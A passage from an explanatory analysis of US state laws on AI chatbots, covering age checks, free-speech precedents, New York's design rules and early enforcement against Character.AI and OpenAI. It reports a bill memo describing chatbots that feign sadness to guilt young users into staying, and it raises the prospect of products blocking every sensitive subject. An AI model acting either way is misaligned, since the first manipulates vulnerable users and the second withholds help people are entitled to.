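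States can answer that the Supreme Court accepted this burden in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It reasoned that adults have no right to avoid age checks for material that a state may keep from children, and that the law burdened them only incidentally.

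That reasoning supports a check before erotic chat much better than a check before ordinary conversation. Role-play and games made up only 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study, far below a third. For New York's limits on opinions and emotions, a closer precedent may be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that children have free-speech rights too, and that a state can't restrict violent material for them the way it restricts sexual material.

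New York's best reply is that it regulates a product's design, not ideas. Brinsa cites the sponsor's memo on the bill, which describes chatbots that feign sadness when young users try to leave, to guilt them into staying. The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, in which people's sadness at parting grew over the month, gives this concern some support. A ban on feigned sadness at the end of a chat is therefore easier to defend than a ban on giving a 16-year-old an opinion about a novel, and courts could uphold only the first.

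How much adults lose by refusing the age check also depends on what companies remove from the restricted version. Most adults will lose little if it leaves out only erotica and pretended affection and still answers questions about contraception, abuse and depression. But if companies respond to a $25,000 penalty by blocking every sensitive subject, unverified adults will lose the most useful conversations along with the risky ones.

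### Enforcement so far

Regulators have so far relied more on older laws than on the new ones. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board filed a complaint in state court against Character.AI's maker, and Kentucky's attorney general is separately suing the company, alleging that it preys on children (Cooley (2026)). The Pennsylvania case followed Governor Josh Shapiro's launch in February of a process for reporting such chatbots. Texas has since joined the states suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

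No penalty under the Illinois act appears to have become public, and no court appears to have awarded damages under SB 243. Ash's withdrawal shows that a law can change what companies offer before anyone enforces it. But a $10,000 fine is a greater threat to a small company with a single mental-health app than to OpenAI, so the most widely used products may not be the first to disappear.
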